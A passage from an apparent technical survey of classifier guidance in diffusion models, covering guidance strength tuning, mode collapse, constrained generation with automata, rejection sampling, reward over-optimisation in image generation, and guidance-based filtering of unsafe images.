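Dhariwal and Nichol also found that less variety is lost when they guide only a low-resolution model and enlarge its pictures with a second, unguided diffusion model. At 512 by 512 pixels, this method raised recall to 0.53, from 0.42 when guiding a single model. Precision fell from 0.87 to 0.84, and FID fell from 7.72 to 3.85.

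### Why guidance misses the tilted distribution

To sample the tilted distribution exactly, a diffusion sampler would have to tilt the distribution of clean images and then add noise. Guidance adds noise first and then tilts the noisy distribution, so at high strengths its samples don't follow the tilted distribution of clean images.

The exact correction is the gradient of a value function, which *GLASS Flows* (2025) adds to the base model's direction at each step. For a classifier, the value function is

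$$V_t(x_t) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y \mid x_0)^s \,\big|\, x_t\,\big]$$

where the average runs over the clean images $x_0$ that could have produced $x_t$. Ordinary guidance follows the gradient of $s \log \mathbb{E}[\,p(y \mid x_0) \mid x_t\,]$ instead. The two agree at $s=1$, and also when $x_t$ leaves no doubt about the clean image.

Suppose again that a noisy image came from one of two clean images, A or B, and that the classifier gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. Let $q$ be the probability that the noisy image came from A. The table shows how fast each expression rises with $q$ at $s=10$. This rate determines how hard the sampler pushes towards A.

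| $q$ | Exact push | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 9.8 |

When A is unlikely, guidance pushes slightly too weakly. Once A is as likely as B, guidance pushes about eight times as hard as the exact push, which is small at that point.

*What does guidance do?* analyses the effect of this extra force for a deterministic sampler and two classes on a line. Its theory covers both classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance, because the two are equivalent when the scores are exact. If the classes occupy separate intervals, almost every sample at high strength lands near the end of its class's interval that is farthest from the other class. The paper calls these samples archetypes.

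If the classes are instead bell curves centred on 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1, the samples move outwards roughly in proportion to the square root of the strength, while the tilted distribution moves much more slowly. At $s=10$, the tilted distribution peaks at about 1.65, but the median sample, found by solving the guided sampler's equation, is at about 3.55, more than two and a half standard deviations above the class mean. This calculation assumes that both networks are perfect, so better training would not remove the discrepancy.

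Strong guidance can also fail because the networks are imperfect. In the interval example, a strongly guided sample first moves past the edge of its class and then returns as the noise disappears. On the way, it passes through regions that rarely came up in the base model's training, where large errors hardly affect the training loss. *What does guidance do?* constructs a case in which such errors leave the sample outside the data. In this case, a high enough strength causes the failure however small the average error is. The construction is artificial, but it may explain the distorted pictures produced at high strengths.

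The same paper also cites a more encouraging result for precision. Wu and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for Gaussian mixtures, guidance never lowers the classifier's confidence in the requested class and never increases the variety of the samples.

### Do masked text models behave the same way?

*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) solves the equations for models that fill in masked tokens, using classifier-free guidance and assuming perfect networks. Under that assumption, the results also apply to classifier guidance, because by Bayes' rule the ratio of conditional to unconditional rates equals the ratio of classifier probabilities used in guided jumps. In practice, a classifier's errors will differ from those of the conditional and unconditional predictions.

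With one token to fill in, guidance samples the tilted distribution exactly. At strength $s$, it multiplies each token's conditional probability by $p(y \mid x)^{s-1}$. If the condition is a positive review and "film" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, each extra unit of strength halves the weight of "film" relative to a word that only positive reviews use. At very high strength, only words unique to positive reviews remain.

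Even with two tokens, guidance does not produce the tilted distribution. It multiplies the correct probability of each pair by a factor that depends on the two tokens separately. It still tends to move probability away from whatever the class shares with other classes.

Guidance on a masked model differs from guidance on images when the class shares no tokens with the others at either position. In that case, guidance changes nothing at any strength, because a masked model has no direction that leads further away from the other classes. In the continuous example, by contrast, guidance crowds the samples against an edge.

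High strength also makes masked sampling numerically harder. As $s$ rises, the tokens appear in a more sudden burst, which a sampler with a fixed number of steps can't follow accurately. In tests with 50 steps, He and colleagues found that the samples approached their final distribution faster as strength rose, as the theory predicts. Beyond a certain point, more strength brought no improvement or made the results worse, and they suspect the sampler was the cause. If a high strength works badly on a masked model, it is therefore worth trying more steps before lowering $s$.

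### Loss of variety and mode collapse

A mode is a cluster of similar outputs, such as pictures of a dog facing left. Mode collapse means that samples concentrate in fewer of these clusters. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, from November 2026, derives an exact formula for mode collapse in a simplified setting. In that setting, the conditional model represents several clusters, while the unconditional model is so crude that it represents only one large blob in the middle.

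Guidance then has two effects. It magnifies the clusters, multiplying each one's distance from the blob's centre by $s$, which exaggerates the cluster's typical features. It also pulls results toward the picture that the sampler would produce if it started from zeros instead of random noise. This happens because the magnified clusters would need starting noise with $s$ times the usual variance. The sampler starts with ordinary noise, so its starting points and results are too close to the centre. This second effect has a limit, and some variety remains at any strength.

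The paper tested this on image models including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX-Klein-9B. To test for the collapse, it used prompts for which FLUX-Klein-9B's pictures split almost evenly between two versions at $s=1$, such as a subject facing left or right. It generated pictures from the same 512 starting noises at each strength. As strength rose, a larger share of the pictures resembled the zero-noise picture, but the other version did not disappear.

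These results apply only to classifier-free guidance, because they depend on the unconditional model being cruder than the conditional one, and guidance with an external classifier doesn't use such a pair. Classifier guidance also loses variety, as the fall in recall in the 2021 table shows, but the cause may be different. The prediction about which version will take over therefore needs a separate test with a classifier.

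*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows two further weaknesses of guidance that replaces the average in the value function with an estimated clean image or a few sampled guesses. Both appear even when the data are bell curves and the reward is quadratic. The samples concentrate too heavily on high rewards within each mode, a form of proxy gaming, and the method fails to pick the modes with higher rewards. A sampler can thus produce an exaggerated version of a mediocre output when the base model could have produced a better one. Raising $s$ makes the exaggeration worse without correcting the choice of mode.

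### Changing the strength during sampling

The strength $s$ can vary from step to step. *GLASS Flows* has the exact formula but still recommends tuning a separate strength for each stage, because it can only approximate the gradient.

The best measurements come from classifier-free guidance of the diffusion language model LLaDA. Zhou and Van de Cruys used reinforcement learning to train a small network to choose the strength during generation. The network could pick from 13 values, equivalent to $s$ between 1 and 4. They then averaged its choices into one fixed schedule per task. For comparison, they tuned a constant strength and six hand-made schedules.

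| Task | Constant | Best hand-made schedule | Learned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include all ten keywords | 71.4% | 73.8% | 74.6% |
| Shorten to 40–80% of the length | 76.0% | 87.2% | 92.8% |
| Turn positive into negative | 99.0% | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| Turn negative into positive | 32.8% | 38.6% | 40.2% |

A program can check length and keywords by counting, so the gains there mean that the texts met those constraints more often. Sentiment was measured by a classifier's score, and the training reward used the same kind of score, so the sentiment gains could come from proxy gaming. The texts also became more predictable to GPT-2, a common measure of fluency, but the reward included that too.

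The learned schedules differed by task. For keywords and length, the strength rose in the first half and then fell. For sentiment, it started high and declined. Copying these shapes may not be enough. On the negative-to-positive task, the learned schedule decreased the strength, but hand-made schedules that did the same reached only 26 or 27 percent, compared with about 38 percent for those that increased it. The level and details of a schedule evidently matter as well as its direction.

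Learning a schedule requires generating many complete texts, because the reward can be computed only once a text is finished. Using the learned schedule afterwards requires no extra computation. A hand-made schedule needs only a few more tuning runs, and on the length task it produced two thirds of the gain.

A simpler option is to switch guidance off partway. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, tested this on LLaDA with 13 kinds of text constraint, 200 prompts for each, and a strength equivalent to $s=3$. They completed partly written texts many times with guidance and many times without it. If the completions satisfied the constraint at nearly the same rate either way, guidance had already had its effect by that point.

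Some prompts succeeded without guidance, some needed it, some did worse with it, and some failed either way. Where guidance helped and a safe stopping point was found, that point typically came between 16 and 42 percent of the way through generation, with more than half of the tokens still masked in the three tasks examined most closely. Compared with full guidance, stopping at each prompt's own point lowered the satisfaction rate by less than 3 percentage points, if at all, on each of the 13 constraints. On one sentiment task, it raised the rate from 66.6 to 70.8 percent, so late guidance had been lowering it.

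The saving is moderate. On 905 prompts with a known stopping point, model calls fell from 128 to 84 per text, while the satisfaction rate fell from 83 to 82 percent. However, finding the stopping points takes many trial runs. In a faster setting that wrote eight tokens at a time after the switch, a single later cut-off for each task outperformed the measured stopping points by 11.6 percentage points, but used about 75 calls instead of 43. A single conservative cut-off is more sensible for most users.

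The same paper explains when a guided step helps at all. For a small extra strength $w$, the change in the chance of success is approximately

$$w \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(\delta, q)$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the base model would succeed from each possible next state, and $\delta$ is what guidance adds to that state's log-probability. The covariance is positive if guidance favours states with higher $q$. The formula also applies to an external classifier. If the classifier's forecasts are perfect, $\delta$ is the logarithm of $q$, so their covariance can't be negative. A little guidance from a perfect classifier is therefore never harmful, and any harm comes from wrong forecasts or too much strength.

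### Correcting the samples by Monte Carlo

Another remedy is to generate several candidates and use the classifier to select one. The simplest version, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ finished outputs and keeps the one with the highest classifier score. In the two-output example, 20 unguided attempts would include the wanted output 88 percent of the time, the same share as $s=3$ gives, but would take 20 times the computation.

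Dandapanthula and Boffi combine best-of-$n$ with a schedule of reduced guidance strength. The schedule prevents exaggeration within a mode, and the selection step finds the better modes. In their simple settings, the combination often comes close to the true tilted distribution. The method needs no new training, so it suits a user who already has a working guided sampler.

Sequential Monte Carlo selects samples during generation instead of at the end. The program runs many samples, called particles, in parallel. After a step, it weights each particle, copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. Four particles with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would yield 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 copies on average.

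With unguided steps, the weight is the particle's new forecast divided by its previous one. Twisted diffusion samplers use guided steps to make good particles more likely. To cancel the bias this introduces, they also multiply the weight by the ratio of the step's probability under the base model to its probability under the guided sampler. Feynman–Kac steering weights and copies particles in the same way but allows more freedom in how to score unfinished samples. Over a whole run, the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving only the score of the finished output. With enough particles, the result approaches the tilted distribution even if the forecasts were poor.

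The number of particles needed may be large. If the forecasts are poor, the program discards good particles early, and after repeated copying most survivors may descend from the same ancestor. A batch can then look much less varied than the distribution it should represent. Computation grows in proportion to the number of particles, though all the survivors are usable outputs.

Li and colleagues select among candidates within a single run. At each step, the base model proposes $M$ possible next states, and the program picks one with probability proportional to $\exp(v/\alpha)$, where $v$ is the forecast reward. The classifier or reward function needs no gradients, so it can be a physics simulation or any other program. They recommend an $M$ of 5 to 20, which multiplies either the memory or the running time by about $M$. In practice, they also often recommend $\alpha = 0$, which means always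 picking the highest-scoring candidate. The method then searches for high scores instead of sampling from the tilted distribution, which makes it more likely to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

### Internal guidance

*Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (McDonald and Bartlett, October 2026) describes a method that changes the input to the base model's network, whereas guidance normally changes the output. The method works on discrete data written as strings of −1 and 1. It appends the reward to each string as one more entry, 1 for success and −1 for failure, so asking for success means tilting towards a 1 in that position.

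The network estimates the clean string $x$ from a noisy one, $u = ax + \sigma z$, where $z$ is random noise. For this it has to weight each possible $x$ by $\pi(x)\exp(-\|u-ax\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\pi$ is the base distribution. Every string of −1s and 1s has the same length as a vector, so the squared terms are constant and only $\exp((a/\sigma^2)\langle u,x\rangle)$ remains. A tilt of strength $\tau$ in direction $v$ multiplies this by another exponential of the same form:

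$$e^{\tau\langle v,x\rangle}\; e^{(a/\sigma^2)\langle u,x\rangle} = e^{(a/\sigma^2)\left\langle u+(\sigma^2/a)\tau v,\;x\right\rangle}$$

The tilted estimate therefore exactly equals the base estimate for a shifted input, with no approximate gradient and no conflict between noising and tilting.

The strength also has a predictable effect, because the tilt multiplies the odds of success by $e^{2\tau}$. In the Sudoku experiments, 5 percent of the training grids were valid, so $\tau = 3$ should raise the odds from 1/19 to about 21, or 95 percent valid grids. The measured share for full 9-by-9 puzzles was 87 percent.

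The shortfall comes from the network, which must produce accurate outputs for shifted inputs that ordinary training never includes. McDonald and Bartlett therefore train it on specially rescaled data. The method's main drawback is that it can't steer an existing base model. Even with this training, errors remain. On 4-by-4 Sudoku, the sampler found 287 of the 288 valid grids but produced some more often than others, while the same sampler with exact estimates passed a test for uniformity. On handwritten digits, one version of the sampler produced the requested class 57.8 percent of the time at a strength where the exact rate was 45.9 percent.

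The 9-by-9 experiment also shows that a model's own reward entry can be an unreliable measure of success. In one version, success followed the predicted curve according to that entry, but the true share of valid grids levelled off near 60 percent. Internal guidance has so far worked only on small problems, so the practical choices for a large image or text model are still schedules, selection and a well-tuned constant strength.

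### A procedure for tuning $s$

Users cannot reliably predict a guided sampler's output from the tilted distribution, so they have to measure that output. The following procedure works for images and text.

1. Fix the sampler, the number of steps and the formula for guidance. A reported strength of 3 may mean $s=3$ or $s=4$, depending on the convention.
2. Choose a judge that did not steer the model or label its training data, and a measure of variety. A cheap measure is to take a few prompts that give two versions about equally often without guidance and to track the share of the commoner one.
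3. Generate a few hundred outputs at each of several widely spaced strengths, such as 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with the same prompts and seeds. With 400 outputs and a satisfaction rate of 80 percent, the standard error is 2 percentage points.
4. At each strength, record the judge's satisfaction rate, the classifier's average probability, quality and variety.
5. Choose the lowest strength whose satisfaction rate is high enough for the purpose, or indistinguishable from the best.
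6. Test that strength and its neighbours on new prompts and seeds. The winner of the first comparison will usually look a little better than it is.

Suppose the first comparison gives these results:

| $s$ | Classifier's average probability | Judge's satisfaction rate | Share of the commoner version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 12% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 41% | 54% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 66% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.93 | 84% | 66% |
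| 8 | 0.99 | 85% | 83% |
| 16 | 1.00 | 71% | 95% |

Going by the classifier alone, we would choose 16. The judge's rates for 4 and 8 differ by less than the standard error, and 8 reduces variety much more, so 4 is the better choice. The final test should include 3 and 5. If the satisfaction rate drops sharply at either, the setting is unstable, and a small change in the prompts could cause a similar drop.

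For images, *What does guidance do?* suggests a quick way to find an upper limit on the strength by counting how many colour values in the finished picture fall outside the valid range before the program clips them. On ImageNet, with an unconditional model, a classifier and 25 DDIM steps, the largest strength that produced no out-of-range values was 5, and the pictures at that strength also looked best. The paper presents this as a minimal demonstration, judged by eye. The count is useful for narrowing the search, but the pictures still need to be judged.

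If no strength reaches the required rate, the recorded figures can help identify what to change. If the classifier probability is high but the satisfaction rate is low, the problem is the classifier. If both are low even at high strength, the gradients may be vanishing or the base model may be barely able to produce the wanted output. If the satisfaction rate is good but variety is poor, the user can switch guidance off earlier, or lower $s$ and select the best of several outputs. Changing the sampler, step count, classifier or base model requires a new comparison.

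## Enforcing a rule and checking that it was obeyed

Tone and topic are matters of degree. Readers disagree about whether a borderline reply is polite, and a method can succeed by making most replies somewhat politer. A hard rule is either obeyed or broken, and one missing bracket is enough to make a JSON file unreadable. Even rare errors accumulate over a text. If each of 64 tokens independently has a 99 percent chance of being acceptable, only about 53 percent of the texts will be valid.

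Classifier guidance makes valid outputs more likely, but it doesn't make invalid ones impossible. An invalid output keeps some probability in the tilted distribution unless the classifier gives it exactly zero probability of being valid, which a softmax never does. A higher guidance strength $s$ reduces the probability of invalid outputs but doesn't eliminate it.

An exact checker, a program that returns 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest, can replace the classifier, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere because small changes to an output rarely change the result. Dandapanthula and Boffi study a base model that produces positive and negative numbers equally often, with a fixed penalty on the negative ones. They prove that exact tilting with a large penalty would make nearly all outputs positive, while guidance that estimates its gradient from a finite number of sampled guesses leaves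 the positive share at one half. They also prove that generating $n$ outputs and keeping the best raises that share to $1-2^{-n}$, or 99.9 percent for $n=10$. A yes-or-no rule therefore needs either a smooth forecast of success during generation or a selection step at the end.

### Computing the forecast exactly

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of permitted strings. The pattern `c(a|u)t`, for example, permits only "cat" and "cut". In *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, Jinwoo Kim, Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick and Loris D'Antoni use such patterns to steer PLAID, a diffusion language model that works on continuous word vectors. At every sampling step, PLAID can convert its noisy vectors into a table of the probability of each token at each position. Their tool, Diffinity, uses this table to compute the probability that a text drawn from it would match the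 pattern. The gradient of that probability's logarithm replaces the classifier's gradient, so the method doesn't require training a classifier.

The calculation uses a finite automaton, a set of states joined by arrows labelled with tokens. For `c(a|u)t`, the letter "c" leads from the start to a second state. From there "a" and "u" lead to two further states, and "t" leads from either of them to the accepting state. Suppose the table gives "c" a probability of 0.7 in first position, "a" 0.3 and "u" 0.5 in second position, and "t" 0.5 in third. Multiplying along each path and adding the results gives

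$$0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.105 + 0.175 = 0.28$$

Longer patterns have too many paths to list. The program therefore keeps one probability for each state, in a vector $\mathbf{p}_k$, and updates it one position at a time:

$$\mathbf{p}_k = \mathbf{p}_{k-1} M_k$$

Each entry of the matrix $M_k$ is the total probability of the tokens that lead from one state to another at position $k$. After the last position, the program adds up the probabilities of the accepting states.

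Unlike the checker's answer, this number changes smoothly with the table. Raising the probability of "t" by 0.1 would raise the total from 0.28 to 0.336, while the same increase for "c" would raise it only to 0.32. So the gradient with respect to the table is largest where the text is furthest from meeting the rule.

Patterns describe characters, but PLAID generates tokens, and the same word can be split into tokens in different ways, such as "ca" and "t" or "c" and "at" for "cat". Diffinity adds an arrow for every token whose characters match a valid stretch of the pattern, so it counts every way of writing the same string.

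The result is exact for the table, but the table treats the positions as independent. Suppose the model gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of one half each, and the rule permits both. Each of their letters then has a probability of one half in the table, so independent draws would produce each word one time in eight. The calculation returns 0.25, although the finished text is certain to be valid. This error shrinks as the noise falls and the model's predictions concentrate on particular words.

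### A test on 180 rules

Seventy of the test rules came from JSON schemas, which specify the fields that a JSON file must contain. The other 110 were patterns for ordinary sentences. One kind required a given word in a given position, another two words with a fixed number of words between them, and another a word of a certain length. The team generated texts of 64 tokens, 10 for each JSON rule and 20 for each sentence rule, and a program checked whether each text matched its rule.

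For comparison, the team trained three noise-aware classifiers. All three received the rule and the noise level, but they differed in how much of PLAID's internal data they received. The training conditions were favourable, with 512 valid examples for each rule in the test. The invalid examples included valid texts with small errors added.

The team measured the classifiers by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random valid text above a random invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

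| Source of guidance | AUC | Valid JSON | Sentence rules met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with vectors, activations and token table | 0.81 | 0% | 2.27% |
| Classifier with noisy vectors only | 0.74 | 0% | 1.45% |
| Classifier with activations only | 0.79 | 0% | 0.14% |
| Exact calculation | – | 68.4% | 92.9% |

With the best classifier, guidance raised the average classifier score from 0.4 to 0.6, but only about 50 of 2,200 sentences met their rule. AUC was even a poor predictor of which classifier would steer best. The one with an AUC of 0.79 did worse than the one with 0.74. AUC measures how well a classifier sorts texts, but guidance follows the classifier's gradient, which can be wrong even when the classifier sorts well. Guidance may also make a text look more like JSON, with more braces and quotation marks, without making it valid JSON.

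The zeros probably overstate how badly classifiers do on hard rules. The team tested them only at strength 2.5, the best setting for the exact method. That method is sensitive to strength and produced only 30.4 percent valid JSON at 1.0. The classifiers had between 2 and 10 million trainable parameters, and each had to learn all 180 rules from about 240,000 training pairs, or about 1,300 per rule. PLAID is also a weak model by current standards, between the two smallest GPT-2 models in capacity. A larger classifier trained for one rule might do much better. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that neither a respectable AUC nor a rising classifier score can show that outputs obey a hard rule.

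The exact method's 68.4 percent also needs qualifying, because it allowed any amount of other text before and after the JSON. When the team required the text to start with the JSON and put an end marker straight after it, so that a program could cut off the rest, the rate fell to 56.8 percent. When it allowed only end markers after the JSON, the rate was 33.6 percent. The team suspects that the drop comes from how PLAID normally writes, since only 5.1 percent of its unguided texts contain an end marker. The selection of schemas also favoured the method, because the team drew 100 and dropped 10 that a regular expression can't represent and 20 whose automata were too large.

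### Constrained decoding

Most software that produces JSON with a language model uses constrained decoding. Before each token, the program removes every candidate that would make a valid ending impossible. In Bayes' rule for the next token, this replaces the forecast probability that the finished text will be valid with 1 if it can still become valid and 0 if it can't.

The same paper tested two such systems. One applied a library called Guidance, unrelated to classifier guidance, to GPT-2 models. The other applied an algorithm called DINGO to LLaDA, the 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the texts were to Llama 3.1, so lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored fluency out of 100. Both columns cover only the sentence rules.

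| System | Valid JSON | Sentence rules met | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, constrained | 77.0% | 20.5% | 68 to 402, by type of rule | 37.2 |
| LLaDA, constrained | 63.3% | about 99% | 222.8 | about 4 |
| PLAID, exact guidance | 68.4% | 92.9% | 60.0 | 35.8 |

The method removes every fatal token but still fails four times in five because the output length is limited. Suppose the rule requires "cat" as the second word, and the model gives "cat" a low probability after the first word it has begun. It can then keep adding letters to that first word until it runs out of tokens. A valid ending was possible at every point, but the model never reached one. An automaton that also counted the remaining tokens would prevent this, but it would need many more states.

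LLaDA met nearly all the sentence rules, but its perplexity rose from 23.9 without constraints to 222.8, and the texts were incoherent. Constrained decoding doesn't account for how likely a valid ending is, so it can accept a token whose only valid continuations are very unlikely. One test rule permitted only sentences that began with "The first rule of Fight Club is" or "It". Under Llama, the first opening is about a million times less likely than the second. GPT-2 Small with constrained decoding produced the first opening in 112 of 200 texts, because "The" is a common first word and the rule then required the rest of the phrase. Guided PLAID never produced it in 180 valid texts.

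Exact guidance also has drawbacks. It reduced PLAID's fluency from 46.0 to 35.8, though perplexity hardly changed from its unguided level of 61.6. Fluency is probably the more informative measure, because ten texts that failed the word-length rules just repeated phrases, yet had an excellent perplexity of 19.6 and a fluency of 1. Guidance with the smallest automaton, which had 71,735 arrows, took 73.6 seconds per text, compared with 33.3 seconds without guidance. Larger automata took longer, and the largest needed more memory than the model.

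For generating JSON with a token-by-token model, these results favour constrained decoding, which succeeded more often even though it had to output only the JSON. Exact guidance is better for rules that leave most of the text open, where forcing a few words can ruin the rest.

### Rejecting failures, and making them rarer

No method in that table meets every rule every time. A program can guarantee compliance by checking each finished output and discarding the failures, but when outputs rarely meet the condition, this wastes nearly all the computation. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2025) reduces the waste with GUARD, which first trains a model to produce valid texts more often and then filters its output.

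They give two reasons why training alone is not enough. First, fine-tuning never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero, so a forbidden text always remains possible. Second, their target is the base model's own distribution restricted to valid texts, and in general no practical token-by-token model can match it exactly. In the proof, a model writes a hard puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and a checker accepts only correct solutions. To match the target, the model would have to avoid every unsolvable puzzle, so it would have to determine whether a puzzle has a solution before writing the puzzle. If P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no efficient model can do this for every puzzle.

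GUARD works as follows:

1. Prompt the base model to follow the rule, which gives a first source of valid texts.
2. Draw texts from the model in training, keep the valid ones, and use them to move it closer to the target distribution. Repeat as its success rate rises.
3. In use, draw texts from the trained model, called the proposal, until one passes the check.

Write $g$ for the target, $a'$ for the proposal and $g'$ for the proposal's output after filtering. The acceptance rate $AR$ is the share of the proposal's texts that pass. Kim and colleagues prove that

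$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, a') = \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, g') - \log AR$$

The first term on the right measures how far the filtered texts depart from the target, and the second grows with the number of rejected attempts. Neither can be negative, so training that reduces the left-hand side lowers the upper bound on both.

| Rule | Accepted, base model | Accepted, GUARD | Attempts per valid text | Training samples |
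|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-token text contains "amazing" | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 → 2.4 | 800,000 |
| A story with a sad opening ends very happily | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 → 3.3 | 1.5 million |

For the first rule, GUARD saves about 433 attempts per text, so it makes up for the 800,000 samples used in training after about 1,850 texts. For the second rule, it needs about 7,600 texts to break even. The true break-even points are later because updating the weights also takes computation. For a few hundred outputs, plain rejection takes less computation.

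Prompting also raised the acceptance rate, with no training, but the accepted texts were less varied. The word "amazing" appeared mostly near the start of the text, and the average similarity between texts was 0.488, compared with 0.365 for the target and 0.372 for GUARD. Filtering guarantees that every text meets the rule, but it can't add variety that the proposal lacks.

A guided sampler can also supply the texts for such a filter. Diffinity produced valid JSON 68.4 percent of the time, but its failures were concentrated in a few difficult rules. For 6 of the 70 JSON rules, none of the first ten texts was valid. If every rule had the average success rate, a valid text would take about 1.5 attempts, and ten failures in a row would happen about once in 100,000 trials. A program that simply retries might run for a very long time on the difficult rules, so it needs a limit on attempts and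 something to return when it reaches the limit.

The guarantee also covers only what the check measures. In the story task, a story ended "very happily" if a sentiment classifier gave its last sentence a score above 0.98. Every story passed, but some readers might still not find the ending happy.

### Proxy gaming

A classifier of beauty or tone can be wrong, unlike a program that checks whether a file is valid JSON, and guidance searches for outputs that score well whether or not they deserve to. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) documents the results of such a search in noise optimisation, a close relative of classifier guidance. This method generates a whole image, scores it, and backpropagates the score to the random noise that the sampler used. It then adjusts the noise and generates the image again, 50 times in all. As in classifier guidance, the base model's weights stay fixed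 and the gradient of an imperfect scorer steers the output.

Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), an existing method, produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it when the prompt asked for a fly and the reward was an aesthetic score. When the prompt asked for a white cat and the reward was darkness, the picture turned almost completely black. A reward for small file size led to a nearly blank picture.

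DNO tries to prevent this by keeping the adjusted noise statistically similar to ordinary noise. Zhai and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. MIRA penalises changes in the distribution of images instead, by minimising

$$-r(x_0) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \sigma_t^2\left(\|s(x_t \mid z_0)\|^2 - \|s(x_t \mid z)\|^2\right)$$

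Here $r$ is the reward, $z_0$ the original noise, $z$ the adjusted noise, $s(\cdot)$ the base model's score, $\sigma_t^2$ the noise variance and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The sum replaces the KL divergence between the images that the two noises would produce, which is too hard to compute. Because the sum compares only the sizes of the scores, the penalty could be zero for two quite different images. It is an open question how closely the sum follows the true divergence.

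Measures that the remedy doesn't use provide better evidence that it works. CMMD, a measure of the distance between two collections of images, was 0.281 between DNO's pictures and the base model's, but only 0.063 between MIRA's and the base model's. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80.3 percent of comparisons, although MIRA's had lower aesthetic scores. That share fell to 55.8 percent on SDXL, a larger base model. MIRA is also slow, taking 5,000 sampling steps per image in 50 rounds of 100. Given the same running time, a sampler that copies and drops particles beat it on aesthetics, winning about 62 percent of comparisons.

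Gaming can occur even when the reward measures exactly what it should. Dandapanthula and Boffi guided the image model FLUX.1 with a reward for brightness in the top right of the picture, and the welder described in the prompt disappeared. A reward for blueness washed the orange out of a fox's fur. They trace part of the problem to how guidance estimates its gradient. Suppose outputs follow a bell curve with variance 1, the reward falls with the squared distance from a target value, and the strength is 1. Exact tilting moves the average output two thirds of the way to the target and reduces the variance to 0.33. Guidance based on one sampled guess per step moves it 108 percent of the way, past the target, and reduces the variance to 0.14.

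Their remedy is to replace the constant strength $\lambda$ with

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda\,\sigma_{1|t}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{1|t}^2$ is the remaining uncertainty about the finished output. Guidance is therefore weakest early in sampling, when it knows least about the result. The formula is exact only for a simple bell curve, and for real images the user has to tune the uncertainty by hand. With this schedule, the fox stayed orange while its sweater and the background turned blue.

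### What reveals it

Gaming raises the steering score, so that score can't be used to detect it. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) usefully pairs an aesthetic reward with two other scores, one for how well the picture matches the prompt and one for human preference. It also measures variety as the average perceptual distance between pictures, both across all prompts and within each prompt. *GARDO* (2025) found in a fine-tuned model the typical pattern of high reward, low diversity and poor results on other measures.

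A separate judge is not independent if it relies on the same network as the reward. In *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models*, Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad (2025) combined gradient guidance with selection among candidates. The aesthetic reward rose to 1.61 times the base model's and CMMD to 3.1 times, while the prompt-matching score stayed at 1.00 times. They conclude that the pictures moved away from the base model's without reward hacking, and their example pictures support this. However, the aesthetic scorer, CMMD and the prompt-matching score all use CLIP, a network that compares images with captions. A picture that exploited errors in CLIP could score well on both the reward and the check. Human raters, or a judge built on a different network, would provide a stronger test.

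Repeating an experiment with different seeds shows which differences are real. Goyal and colleagues used a single seed throughout. Zhai and colleagues used five, with GPT-4o as the judge, and reported standard errors. On simple animal prompts, MIRA won 80.0 percent of comparisons with DNO, with a standard error of 2.2 points, which is a clear result. It won 53.9 percent against another method, DyMO, but the standard error was 8.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. With one seed, the second result might have looked like a clear win or loss.

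### Keeping forbidden content out of images

*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested guidance as a safeguard against nudity, violence and the imitation of particular artists' styles. The nudity and violence tests used prompts that other researchers had designed to get past safety measures. The main base model was Stable Diffusion 1.4.

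They compared two forms of guidance. Safe data guidance is ordinary classifier guidance through the estimated clean image, with a safety classifier. Safe text embedding guidance, or STG, uses the same classifier, but its gradient moves $c$, the vectors that encode the prompt, instead of the noisy image:

$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g(\hat x_0)$$

Here $g$ is the safety score, $\hat x_0$ is the estimated clean image and $\rho$ is the strength. The base model then generates an image for a slightly different request, so the classifier is less likely to push pixels into unnatural patterns.

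The table gives results for nudity. Similarity compares each picture with the one the unprotected model makes from the same prompt, where 1 means identical. SLD uses a form of classifier-free guidance to steer away from a written description of unsafe content, and SAFREE filters the encoded prompt.

| Method | Judged safe | Similarity | Seconds per 4 images | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 8% | – | 15.8 | 8 GB |
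| SLD | 76% | 0.65 | 22.7 | 14 GB |
| SAFREE | 36% | 0.73 | 23.2 | 14 GB |
| STG, fast setting | 79% | 0.90 | 23.9 | 45 GB |
| STG, slow setting | 92% | 0.84 | 50.8 | 45 GB |

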